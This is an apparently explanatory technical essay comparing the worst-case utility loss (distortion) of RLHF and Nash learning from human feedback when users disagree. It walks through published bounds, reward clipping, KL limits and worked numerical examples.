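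Ratios can also exaggerate the harm. When β rises from 5 to 10 in the worked example, the ratio grows enormously, but the utility that users lose falls from 0.16 to 0.10 because a is worth less. The example can easily be changed to show a large loss. If β stays at 10, a is worth 0.5 to the majority, and the minority is 1.4% of users, then a has an average utility of 0.49 and b has 0.014. The ratio is only 35, but users lose almost half of the utility scale. Although a beats b in 98% of direct comparisons, RLHF still ranks b above a if c appears more than about 2,200 times as often as either a or b.

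### When the two responses in a pair are not independent

So far we have assumed that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from μ. Gölz and colleagues also consider developers who choose pairs so that certain responses tend to appear together. In this wider setting, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a developer keeps revising a response and asks judges to compare each version only with the one before it. Users fall into three equal groups, and the first version gives everyone a utility of 1/3. Each revision reduces the utility of the group that likes the current version most to zero, and raises the utility of each other group by a little less than half of what that group lost. Average utility falls, but two of the three groups prefer the new version.

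With β at 5, the second version is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two, so the average falls from 0.333 to 0.325. Members of the losing group pick the second version only 16% of the time, 34 points below one half. Members of the other groups pick it 68% of the time, 18 points above. The second version still wins 50.9% of the comparisons, because the logistic curve again shrinks the large loss more than the smaller gains, and two gains of 18 points outweigh one loss of 34.

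The developer can repeat this step forever. Each version beats the previous one but has lower average utility. By the tenth version, average utility is 0.170, about half its starting value.

The reward model fits these data almost perfectly. Because the comparisons are between neighbouring versions, each gap between scores can be set to match the observed win rate, and the scores rise at every step. RLHF with no binding KL limit then gives everyone the last version. The mythical user would pick the tenth version over the first 68% of the time. Real users would do so only 33% of the time, but the judges have almost never compared these two versions.

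As the chain grows longer, average utility approaches zero and the distortion grows without limit, though utility falls more and more slowly. At a β of 5, a tenfold loss requires a chain of more than two hundred versions, each narrowly beating the last, and almost no comparisons between versions further apart. A few such comparisons could reveal the problem to a developer who looked for it.

The three-joke example behind the exponential result needs data full of responses that π_ref avoids, but the chain does not. In the chain, π_ref gives every version equally often, and the judges also see every version about equally often, except the first and last, which appear half as often. The loss comes entirely from how the developer pairs the responses, so matching their frequencies in the data to π_ref would not be enough to protect users unless the developer also paired them suitably.

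Independent pairing prevents this kind of drift because every response then faces the same mix of opponents. A later version would have to do well against the early ones too, and losing to them would lower its Borda score. The upper bounds for RLHF without a KL limit therefore depend on independence. The exponential lower bound does not need it, and Gölz and colleagues note that the bound also holds in the wider setting.

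### The case that the proof leaves open

Gölz and colleagues state that their exponential result relies on a large difference between μ and π_ref. They leave open what happens when the two are equal. For that case, they know only the lower bound of (1 − o(1))β, which already holds without a KL limit. Because they have no upper bound for RLHF under a KL limit, their paper neither shows nor rules out an exponential loss when μ and π_ref are equal.

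They call it a pressing question because developers use RLHF so widely, and suggest looking for other conditions that would guarantee a smaller loss.

The paper appeared in May 2025 and was presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year. The NeurIPS abstract still attributes an exponential or even unbounded distortion to RLHF and DPO, "depending on how comparison pairs are sampled". The claim was therefore, from the start, about an algorithm combined with a way of collecting data.

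The matched case is hard because the link with the Borda count gives only the order of the rewards, while RLHF under a KL limit also depends on the gaps between them. Without a limit, it is enough to know which response has the highest reward. With one, RLHF has to divide a fixed budget among several responses, and the division depends on how far apart their rewards are. In the three-joke example, RLHF pursued c at one chance in a million because its reward was 3.3 higher, not merely because it came first. An upper bound for RLHF under a KL limit therefore has to control the sizes of the gaps as well.

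## Nash learning, which keeps the loss small on the same data

In the three-joke example, NLHF gets the same comparisons as RLHF, drawn from the same μ, and has the same reference policy and KL budget, but it gives everyone the pun. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion never exceeds the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. Much of the case against RLHF rests on this contrast, because it shows that RLHF's exponential loss doesn't come from missing information.

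### A game between two policies

NLHF works from the win rate of every pair, expressed as a margin:

M(x, y) = p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x).

A response that wins 71% of its comparisons with another has a margin of 0.42 over it, and two responses that tie have a margin of zero.

Now imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy from the KL ball. Each policy produces a response, and a randomly chosen user picks the better one. The first player's payoff is the average margin,

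payoff(π₁, π₂) = E[M(x, y)], over x drawn from π₁ and y drawn from π₂,

and the second player's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign. NLHF selects the policy whose worst payoff is highest:

π_NLHF = the π₁ in the KL ball that maximises the minimum of payoff(π₁, π₂) over all π₂ in the KL ball.

If both players choose this policy, neither can gain by switching to another. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues, introduced the method. One reason for it was that giving each response a single score forces people's pooled preferences into a consistent order, but real preferences can form cycles, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

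Without a KL limit, NLHF is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Fishburn developed in the 1980s. The rule assigns each response a probability instead of picking a single winner. If one response beats every other in majority contests, it gets a probability of 1. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule divides the probability among the responses in the cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues, recommends the rule for language models partly because it needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect.

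In the earlier cycle of a, b and c, NLHF gives each response a third of the time. Showing b to the judges twice as often changed RLHF's choice, but it does not affect NLHF, because each pair's win rate stays the same however often the pair appears.

Maximal lotteries are also unaffected by exact copies of a response. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the result, however close they are to the original. This matters because language models can produce many paraphrases of one answer.

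### Why the loss cannot exceed the floor

The proof for NLHF is shorter than the one for RLHF without a KL limit. It has three steps.

1. The game is symmetric, so a player who copies the opponent's policy always gets a payoff of zero. No policy can therefore guarantee more than zero. Because the KL ball is closed and convex, a standard theorem of game theory ensures that some policy guarantees exactly zero. NLHF selects such a policy, so it wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every policy in the ball.
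2. Let π* be the policy in the ball with the highest average utility. Nobody knows which policy this is, but it is a permitted opponent, so π_NLHF wins at least half its comparisons against it.
3. The lemma that bounds win rates by average utilities applies to every pair of responses. Averaging its upper bound over responses x from π_NLHF and y from π* gives

0 ≤ E[p(x ≻ y)] − 1/2 ≤ β(L·AvgUtil(π_NLHF) − ℓ·AvgUtil(π*)).

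Rearranging this gives a guarantee equal to the floor, or about β/2 when β is large:

AvgUtil(π*) / AvgUtil(π_NLHF) ≤ L/ℓ.

RLHF has no counterpart to the second step, because a high reward means that a response does well against responses drawn from μ, which may be nothing like those π* gives. NLHF's guarantee holds against every policy that the budget permits, including the best one.

The same bound holds for any reference policy π_ref, any budget τ, and any μ that gives every response some chance of appearing. It also holds when the two responses in a pair are not independent, provided that every pair sometimes appears. The chain of ever-worse revisions, on which RLHF's loss is unbounded, therefore cannot raise NLHF's loss above the floor. The proof also works if the KL limit is replaced by any other limit under which the permitted policies form a closed convex set.

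Gölz and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds when a KL penalty on each player's payoff replaces the fixed budget. The benchmark is then the best policy that is no further from π_ref than the one NLHF returns.

At a β of about 4.6, the bound is 2.34, so average utility is always at least 43% of the best available. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case. But the reference policy might already have done better, so the bound doesn't guarantee that training helps. In the recipe example with a limited KL budget, NLHF favours the short recipe, as RLHF does, and leaves users worse off than before training. When there are only two responses, both methods follow the majority, so NLHF has no advantage.

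### The three jokes again

NLHF has an advantage when a third response distorts the reward model's scores for the other two. In the joke example, β is 5, and the pun (a) beats the Latin joke (b) in 71% of direct comparisons, a margin of 0.42. If the reference policy never gives the stronger model's joke (c), every permitted policy is a mixture of a and b, so the game depends only on that margin. NLHF therefore always gives a, which is also the best permitted choice. The comparisons with c, which caused the distortion in the reward model, have no effect on NLHF.

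If π_ref gives c a small probability, c becomes part of the game. With the same values as before and a KL budget of 1, the equilibrium gives these average utilities.

| Probability of c under π_ref | RLHF | NLHF | Best permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| 10^(−30) | 0.088 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| 10^(−130) | 0.033 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.194 | 0.194 |

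At one in a million, NLHF raises the chance of c to about 4%, less than half the chance under RLHF. NLHF still serves users better, because it uses the rest of its budget to move from b to a and produces a about 95% of the time.

In the version with β = 10, where RLHF's ratio approached 500, NLHF again gives users *a*. Its guarantee at that β is 5.0, so its ratio would stay far below 500 for any other population too.

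### What NLHF has to know

All these results assume that the developer knows the win rate of every pair. With 100 responses to a prompt, RLHF fits 100 scores, but there are 4,950 pairwise win rates to know. Some of the pairs that matter most may rarely appear in the data.

Gölz and colleagues calculate what a finite sample costs. With n users who each supply one comparison, and m responses, NLHF's average utility can fall below the guaranteed share of the optimum by an amount of order

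(1/β) · √(log(mn) / (n·μ_min²)) + log(mn) / (n·β·μ_min²),

where μ_min is the probability of the rarest response under μ. The square appears because two rare responses seldom turn up in the same pair. If 100 responses are equally common, 1/μ_min² is 10,000, and n has to be many times larger than that before the error becomes small.

In the joke example, only one in 401 comparisons between different jokes is between a and b. About 25 comparisons of a and b would give the right majority roughly 98% of the time, so this one prompt would need about 10,000 comparisons in total. When β is 10, the example needs more lopsided data, and the total rises to about 1.5 million.

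These numbers are large, but they aren't a reason to prefer RLHF. After 10,000 comparisons, the lead of b over a in their contests with c is only about as large as its sampling error, so a developer would need still more data before RLHF reliably made its mistake. In this example, if there is enough data to make the exponential loss a real danger, there is more than enough for NLHF to avoid it.

For a language model, the formula no longer gives a useful guarantee. If the rarest response has a probability of 10^(−130), n would have to exceed 10^260. Almost no exact pair of texts appears twice in real preference data, so a developer cannot estimate win rates by counting and has to train a preference model instead. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people would choose the first. It must compare the two responses directly, because a network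 that scored each one separately and then compared the scores would be a reward model again and would repeat the same error.

This weakens the claim that NLHF does not depend on μ. A preference model learns from comparisons drawn from μ, and it may be unreliable for pairs unlike those. If nearly all its training pairs included c, it could misjudge how a compares with b by generalising from comparisons with c. The proof rules out this error only when the win rates are known or when each pair has enough comparisons of its own. In principle the data contain the information NLHF needs, but a neural network may not extract it.

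Choosing the pairs differently can reduce the number of comparisons needed. To improve a policy, a developer only needs to know how well each response does against the policy's current mixture, not an accurate win rate for every pair. Brodkey and colleagues use this in a learning method that draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other at random from the rest. The number of comparisons it needs grows with m − 1, rather than with m(m − 1)/2 as it does when all pairs are equally likely.

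Consider 100 responses, a KL budget of 1 and a β of 5, with all users treated as one group. By their formula, about 4.4 million comparisons are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that average utility is at most 0.04 below the share of the optimum that NLHF guarantees. With random pairs, the number is about 230 million. Such formulas are conservative, and the method may need far fewer comparisons in practice. But the 4.4 million figure applies only if people judge new responses throughout training, while ordinary preference datasets are collected in advance.

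### Training by self-play

Halpern and colleagues explain that linear programming can find the equilibrium exactly when the list of responses is short and there is no KL limit. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so developers use self-play. The model generates responses, and a preference model compares them with responses from an opponent, usually a current or earlier version of the same model. Training then makes the winning kind of response more likely.

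Simple self-play can keep looping through the same policies. In the cycle of a, b and c, the best reply to a policy that always gives a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a, so a model that always moved to the best reply would never settle on the equal mixture.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* offers two ways to steady the process. In Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the initial one, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities. When the policy is a table of probabilities, the current policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, so there is no need to store and average earlier policies. In Nash-EMA, the opponent is a network whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters, with recent ones weighted most.

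*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, instead of simple tables. It first analyses a basic form of self-play and proves that the final policy converges with high probability, but it also finds a possible source of instability. To address this, the paper places the self-play updates inside a proximal point method, which solves a series of easier games, each with an added penalty for moving far from the previous solution. A practical version of this approach is called Nash Prox.

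The basic form of self-play in that paper is equivalent to an online version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. Gölz and colleagues point out that ordinary IPO, trained on a fixed set of comparisons, optimises the Borda score, as RLHF does when there is no KL limit. In the online version, the opponents come from the policy being trained, and the process leads to a Nash equilibrium. Much of the difference between NLHF and RLHF therefore comes from whether responses have to beat opponents from μ or from the policy itself.

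### Why win rates are weak evidence

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tested its algorithms by training language models to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* applied Nash Prox to the post-training of language models. These experiments show that training by self-play is feasible at that scale, but not whether NLHF gives users more average utility than RLHF or DPO. Win rate, the usual measure for comparing language models, is poorly suited to settling that question.

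At equilibrium, the NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons with every policy in the KL ball, including the one RLHF would choose from the same ball. A win over RLHF therefore mainly confirms that training worked and the preference model was accurate. It does not show that users are better off on average.

Suppose β is 5 and a new policy raises utility by 0.35 for 74% of users and lowers it by 1 for the other 26%. Average utility does not change, yet the new policy wins 63% of comparisons with the old one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the highest win rate possible without a gain in average utility. A win rate of 55% or 60% over RLHF can therefore occur even when the average user is worse off, while 70% would be evidence of a gain. The threshold rises with β.

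These figures also depend on the assumption that the judges are the users. When another language model judges the responses, its preferences may not match those of any particular population, so the win rate is even less informative about average utility.

A direct test needs ratings that show how much each person values each response. Brodkey and colleagues built one from people's ratings of four coffees. They trained NLHF on a single simulated comparison per person and measured average utility with other people's ratings. NLHF achieved higher average utility than an untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often, though it left several groups of users worse off. The study mainly compared NLHF with a method that serves different groups differently, and its main results include neither RLHF nor DPO. The study supports the idea that NLHF can raise average utility from one comparison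 per person, but it does not measure how much of that gain RLHF would have missed.

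## The case against the data: RLHF when comparisons match the reference policy

Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs under a KL limit when people judge responses drawn from the reference policy. Oko and colleagues took up that question in a paper for an ICLR workshop in 2026 and then for ICML. The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". They conclude that with matched data, RLHF's distortion grows at most linearly with β.

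### What the theorems claim

The theorems concern RLHF with reward clipping, which means that the developer limits the learned reward to a fixed range before training the policy on it. Oko and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on distortion for several regimes of KL strength. In one regime, which they describe as representative, the distortion is

Θ̃(βB).

The mismatch bound, B, is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that μ and π_ref give to the same response. If judges see some response 100 times as often as π_ref would produce it, B is at least log 100, or about 4.6. The symbol Θ̃ means that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to βB, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Up to those factors, no population loses more than this, and some population loses this much.

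When μ and π_ref are identical, every log ratio is zero. B only has to be an upper bound, so we can set B = 1, and βB becomes β. Setting B = 0 would give a distortion of zero, which is impossible because distortion is never below 1. For this case Oko and colleagues state a distortion of O(β), which is optimal up to a constant because no method can guarantee less than about β/2 from one comparison per user.

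The table gives βB with all constants and logarithmic factors left out. The last column gives e^β for comparison.

| β | B = 1 | B = 2.3 (tenfold mismatch) | B = 4.6 (hundredfold) | B = 13.8 (millionfold) | e^β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| 4.6 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 63 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 46 | 138 | 22,026 |

The table shows how fast its entries grow. Raising β from 4.6 to 10 roughly doubles βB but multiplies e^β by more than 200, and going from a tenfold to a millionfold mismatch multiplies βB by only six. The entries don't predict actual losses, since the missing constants could make those losses much larger or smaller.

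### The three jokes with matched data

The joke example shows why matching helps. With β at 5, the pun (a) has an average utility of 0.194, the Latin joke (b) 0.030, and the stronger model's joke (c) 0.970. RLHF ranked b above a because judges saw c 200 times as often as they saw a or b, while π_ref almost never produced c.

Suppose instead that the developer draws both jokes in each pair from π_ref, which gives c once in a million times and otherwise splits evenly between a and b. Only about one in 250,000 comparisons between different jokes now includes c. The rest are between a and b, and a wins 71% of them. Comparisons with c are now too rare to affect how closely the reward model fits this win rate, so it scores a 0.89 above b, the gap that reproduces the 71%. Joke c still gets the highest reward, about 3.0 above a, because with unlimited data even very rare comparisons determine its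 score.

With a KL budget of 1 and no clipping, the average utilities are as follows.

| Probability of c under π_ref | RLHF, judges see mostly c | RLHF, matched data | NLHF | Best permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.187 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| 10^(−30) | 0.088 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| 10^(−130) | 0.033 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |

Matching the comparisons to the reference policy removes almost all of the loss. In the first row, RLHF does slightly better than NLHF because it raises the chance of c to about 5%, compared with 4% for NLHF. Matching also removes almost all of the loss in the version with β = 10, where the ratio approached 500. There, the pun wins 73% of its comparisons with the Latin joke, and RLHF with matched data ranks it first.

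The match doesn't have to be exact, either. The next table shows what happens to the ranking as judges see c more often.

| How many times as often as a or b judges see c | Share of c among the jokes shown | Reward of a minus reward of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.46 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.10 |
| 109 | 98% | 0.00 |
| 200 | 99% | −0.05 |

If π_ref never gives c, B is infinite in every row except the first, because judges then see a response that π_ref cannot produce. Yet RLHF with a budget of 1 gives everyone the pun until c makes up more than 98% of the jokes shown. A large B therefore makes a large loss possible, but not necessarily likely. To tell whether a particular dataset causes harm, a developer would also need to know which responses the extra comparisons involve and how the users disagree about them.

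Learning the ranking of a and b also takes fewer comparisons with matched data. About 25 are enough, instead of about 10,000 with the c-heavy data, because nearly every comparison between different jokes now compares a with b directly. But a real dataset of matched comparisons would almost certainly never include c, so the reward model would have to estimate c's score without any data on it. If the estimate were too low, users would lose little, because excluding c lowers the best permitted average only from 0.229 to 0.194. Users could lose more if the reward model wrongly gave a very high score to a bad response missing from the data.

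*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes that danger without any disagreement between users. A reward model with a low average error on its training data is only guaranteed to be accurate for responses that are common in those data, and optimising a policy against it can move the policy towards rare ones. The error in the joke example has a different cause, since it persists with unlimited data, but in both cases the reward is least reliable for comparisons that are rare in the data. Matched data concentrate the judgments on responses that the model gives before training, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy near them.

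Matching in this sense concerns only the responses. A developer can also collect judgments on prompts unlike those the model will later receive, so *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats a mismatch in prompts separately from a mismatch in policies. The distortion framework does not address the mismatch in prompts.

### What reward clipping does

Clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. For a range from −R to R,

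clipped r(x) = min(R, max(−R, r(x))).

Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices. The effect of clipping therefore depends on both R and where the developer puts the zero. Suppose R is 2 and zero is the mean reward of the jokes shown to judges.

With matched data and c at one in a million, a and b have rewards of about 0.45 and −0.45, which clipping does not change. Clipping lowers the reward of c from 3.4 to 2, so RLHF puts slightly less of its budget into c, and average utility drops from 0.228 to 0.222.

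Clipping has a much larger effect with the c-heavy data. Joke c is now the typical joke, with a reward near zero, and the rewards for a and b are about 3.3 lower. Clipping moves both to −2, which erases the false lead of b over a. If π_ref never produces c, RLHF with a KL penalty then keeps the even split between a and b, and users stay at the 0.112 they had before training instead of falling to 0.030. The best policy would still give them 0.194. Clipping to a range from −5 to 5 would have changed nothing. If the reward model had ranked a and b correctly, the narrower range would have erased that correct ranking too.

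Clipping also limits how far training can move the model. Under a KL penalty, the developer could always keep π_ref and pay no penalty. The trained policy must therefore earn at least λ·KL more reward than π_ref does, and when all rewards lie between −R and R, it can earn at most 2R more. Hence

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/λ.

A similar limit applies to the probability of each response. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) includes a lemma that if two reward functions differ by at most d on every response, the policies they produce under the same penalty assign each response log-probabilities that differ by at most 2d/λ. A reward of zero for every response leaves π_ref unchanged, and a clipped reward differs from zero by at most R. So with R = 2 and λ = 1, training can raise or lower any response's probability by at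 most a factor of e^4, or about 55.

Clipping matters for the theory because it caps the gaps between rewards, and Gölz and colleagues had identified the size of those gaps as a major obstacle to an upper bound for RLHF. But clipping also changes what RLHF maximises, even with more data, so the theorems of Oko and colleagues are about a modified RLHF. Gölz and colleagues proved their exponential lower bound for rewards without clipping.

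Clipping the reward is also different from clipping the KL penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* analyses KL clipping, in which the developer computes the penalty from a truncated log ratio between the trained policy and π_ref.

### How the strength of the KL limit changes the loss

The same flawed reward model can do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on λ. On the same c-heavy data, without clipping, the reward model scores b about 0.05 higher than a. If π_ref gives a and b equally often and never gives c, training multiplies the odds of b against a by e^(0.05/λ). The fair benchmark is the best policy that moves no further from π_ref than RLHF did.

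| KL coefficient λ | Share of answers in which RLHF gives b | Average utility under RLHF | Best at the same distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.110 | 0.114 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.092 | 0.132 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.031 | 0.193 | 6.2 |

With a strong penalty, RLHF moves only slightly in the wrong direction, and the benchmark cannot move much either. As the penalty weakens, the small error in the reward comes to determine the policy. With matched data, the ratio is 1 in every row because *a* has the higher reward and RLHF moves towards it as far as the penalty allows.

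If π_ref gives c even a tiny probability, RLHF with a weak enough KL penalty gives everyone c, as it does with no penalty. In general, its loss then falls back to that of the Borda count. Intermediate penalties are dangerous because they are weak enough for RLHF to choose freely among common responses but too strong for it to reach a rare one.

A single formula for all KL strengths would hide these differences. The βB bound applies to one regime, which Oko and colleagues call representative, but it does not necessarily hold for a developer who trains with a much stronger or weaker penalty.

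### Why the mismatch counts by its logarithm

A millionfold mismatch contributes a factor of only about 14 to βB. The KL divergence gives an intuition for this, because its penalty for rare responses also grows with the logarithm of their rarity.

In the joke example, suppose c dominates the data. If π_ref gives c once in a million times, B is about 13.8, and a policy with a budget of 1 can give c at most 9.5% of the time. If π_ref gives c with probability 10^(−30), B is about 69 and the maximum falls to 1.6%. At 10^(−130), B is about 299 and the maximum is 0.34%. Multiplying each maximum by B gives 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0, so for large B the maximum is close to the budget divided by B.

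Even if judges have seen an excellent response many times and the reward model scores it correctly, a policy with a fixed budget can produce only about 1/B as much of it. Making the response a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to B. This explains how a loss could grow in proportion to B instead of e^B. It does not prove the theorem, because distortion compares RLHF with the best permitted policy, which faces the same limit.

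The logarithm can still be large for long texts. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens (words or parts of words). If the source of the judged responses gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability only 10% higher than π_ref does, the probabilities of the whole answer differ by a factor of about 190 million. B is then at least 19.

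### What matched data leave unsolved

In their summary for general readers, Oko and colleagues conclude that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences, which they see as theoretical support for using it. They concede that some loss is unavoidable under a mismatch, but describe it as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The matched case supports the first conclusion well, as long as "break down" means an exponential loss, but it does not show that RLHF with matched data serves users as well as NLHF. Matching would change nothing in the recipe example, which has only two responses, so every informative comparison is between the same pair. RLHF would still leave users worse off than before training. NLHF does no better there, but the two methods' guarantees differ when there are more responses.

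Even with matched data, RLHF's worst case at a β of 5 is at least about 3.5, against NLHF's limit of 2.5. "Optimal up to a constant" allows a gap this large or larger. Bounds of 2β and 10β are both O(β), but at a β of 4.6 the first guarantees users about a ninth of the best achievable average utility and the second about a forty-sixth. Theorists care about the difference between β and e^β because it determines what happens as β grows, but at values of β that seem plausible for human judges, the constant may matter just as much.

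The bounds are tight in the representative regime up to constants and logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove B from RLHF's worst case there. A developer who wants a better guarantee in that regime has to bring μ closer to π_ref or use a different method. NLHF's guarantee does not depend on B if the developer knows the win rate of every pair.

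## Whether the two results conflict, and what would tell them apart

A loss that grows like e^β is compatible with one that grows like βB if B itself grows exponentially with β, as it does in the proof by Gölz and colleagues. But RLHF without reward clipping can also have an exponential loss when the mismatch is far smaller, so the size of B cannot be the whole explanation.

### The assumptions side by side

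| | Gölz and colleagues | Oko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Unclipped | Clipped (no range in the abstract) |
| KL limit | A fixed budget, equal to 1 in the full proof | Several strengths of KL regularisation; βB holds in a "representative" one (no definition in the abstract) |
| The two responses in a pair | Independent draws from μ; the result also holds for some dependent pairs | Draws from μ (no mention of independence in the abstract) |
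| Mismatch | B above 2e^β in the bad cases | Any B |
| Benchmark | The best policy within the same KL budget | The "optimal average utility" (no list of permitted policies in the abstract) |
| Result | Some cases lose a factor of e^Ω(β) | The worst case is βB, up to constants and logarithms |

The 2025 proof works only if RLHF gives the Latin joke (b) almost always, because even a small share of the stronger model's joke (c) would raise average utility too much. Gölz and colleagues therefore make c so rare under π_ref that no permitted policy can give it more than a fraction e^(−β) of the time. A permitted policy can give c at most 2 / log(1/ε) of the time, where ε is the probability of c under π_ref, so they choose ε small enough that log(1/ε) exceeds 2e^β. Since c makes up nearly all the data, B is about log(1/ε) and also exceeds 2e^β.

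The exact condition in the proof is even stricter. At β = 5, it requires B to exceed 2,400, so the probability of c under π_ref must be below 10^(−1,000). The product βB is then above 12,000, while the loss in this case is a factor of about 3. The exponential lower bound is therefore compatible with a worst case of order βB, whether or not the 2025 example falls within the representative regime.

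Gölz and colleagues needed only some ε that worked, and did not look for the largest. But with a KL budget of 1, an exponential loss in this example does require an exponential B. Always choosing b uses about 0.69 of the budget. RLHF can use the remaining 0.31 on c, which has the highest reward, and so chooses c at least about 0.3/B of the time. Nearly everyone values c at 1, so average utility cannot fall much below 0.3/B.

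### A much smaller mismatch at a different KL strength

The proof sketch in the main text of the 2025 paper uses a budget of log 2, or about 0.69, instead of 1. This matters a great deal because moving from an even split to b then uses nearly all of RLHF's budget, leaving almost none for c.

If c dominates the data in the same population and β is large, the reward model scores b about 0.35 above the pun (a) and about β − 2.4 below c. If the developer sets the KL coefficient λ to 0.35/β, training multiplies the odds of b against a by e^(0.35/λ) = e^β, so a nearly disappears. It also multiplies the odds of c against b, by a factor whose logarithm is about 2.8β(β − 2.4). If c starts out too rare for that factor to make up the difference, it stays negligible. A mismatch B of order β² is therefore enough.

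The next table gives the loss when c ends up with odds of e^(−β) against b. The benchmark is the best policy at the same distance from π_ref.

| β | B | βB | Best average utility divided by RLHF's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 225 | 2,250 | 199 |
| 20 | 1,014 | 20,300 | 2.2 million |

The loss exceeds βB once β passes about 14, and the gap then grows exponentially, so no constant or logarithmic factor can make up the difference. A bound of order βB therefore cannot hold for unclipped RLHF at every KL strength. Judges with a β of 14 would pick a worthless response over a perfect one only about once in a million comparisons, so this matters more for the theory than for any real dataset.

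Either clipping or the KL regime in the 2026 theorem must exclude this case. Clipping could do so by setting a and b to the same minimum reward, which would erase b's false lead. But a and b are less than β below c, so clipping would leave the error unchanged if its range extended β or more on either side of c's reward. The KL regime would then have to rule out a penalty as weak as 0.35/β. The abstract of Oko and colleagues gives neither the clipping range nor the permitted values of λ, so it does not settle which condition excludes the case. If clipping does, developers could avoid the exponential loss either by clipping rewards or by matching the data more closely.

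### Which cause to blame

The exponential loss requires four conditions: users who disagree, data that differ greatly from π_ref, a KL limit of a certain strength, and a method that reduces all comparisons to one score per response. Removing any one of them prevents the loss. If all users had the same utilities, one set of scores would fit every win rate exactly, whatever μ was. Without the KL limit, RLHF would give everyone c. With matched data, RLHF would rank a above b. NLHF, which does not reduce comparisons to one score per response, favours a even on the mismatched data.

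Developers cannot make their users agree, and they have good reasons to keep a KL limit. That leaves the data and the method.

The best argument for blaming the data is that, with matched comparisons, RLHF's worst case is within a constant factor of the lower bound. A reward model is an estimate, and it is poor where there is little evidence. A developer who shows judges almost nothing but c, then uses the reward model to choose between a and b, has collected the wrong comparisons. In this sense Oko and colleagues are right that the exponential loss is not "a fundamental property of the algorithm".

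The best argument for blaming RLHF is that the judges answered the right question and RLHF produced a result that contradicts their answers. The mismatched data still show that users prefer a to b, and NLHF follows that preference when the win rates are known. If RLHF is safe only under a condition that developers have to check, and NLHF is safe without it, needing that condition looks like a defect of RLHF.

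The chain of ever-worse revisions adds to this case, because RLHF's loss there is unbounded even with a small B. The example is evidence against mismatch as a complete explanation, but much weaker evidence against blaming the data, because the developer also chooses which responses to pair.

A third remedy makes the choice between data and algorithm look less sharp than it first appears. A developer can keep the old comparisons and give each one a weight of

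w(x, y) = π_ref(x)·π_ref(y) / (μ(x)·μ(y)).

With unlimited data, reward fitting then has the same objective as if both responses had come from π_ref. In the joke example, with β at 5 and π_ref producing c once in a million responses, comparisons of a with b would count 100 million times as much as comparisons of a with c. The reward model would again score a higher than b by 0.89. The developer has collected no new data and still trains a single reward model, so this could equally be called a fix to the data or to the algorithm.

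Reweighting suggests a more exact diagnosis, which is that ordinary maximum likelihood weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, even if the trained model will never have to choose between them. Collecting matched data makes those frequencies appropriate, reweighting corrects them afterwards, and NLHF avoids using them by treating each pair's win rate separately.

Procaccia and colleagues' reward-fitting method, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, already makes this kind of correction. It gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, so adding another paraphrase barely changes the rewards. Its weights depend on how crowded each region of the response space is, rather than on π_ref, but they enter the objective in the same way, as the product of the two responses' weights.

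Reweighting cannot supply comparisons that nobody made, so in the c-heavy data the fit would depend almost entirely on the few comparisons between a and b. For long texts, small differences per token produce enormous probability ratios, and each weight is the product of two such ratios, one for each response. A developer would therefore have to cap the weights, which would restore some of the mismatch.

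### What remains when the data match

Matching the data does not remove all of RLHF's excess distortion. With no KL limit and a β of 5, the known bounds put RLHF's worst case between 1.4 and 2 times the floor, and this factor approaches 2 as β grows.

This residual loss is a modest argument for NLHF. The loss could be larger under a KL limit, because the O(β) bound of Oko and colleagues hides a constant. Their lay summary describes matched RLHF as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". That is too generous for the worst case, because even the floor is well above 1 when β is 5.

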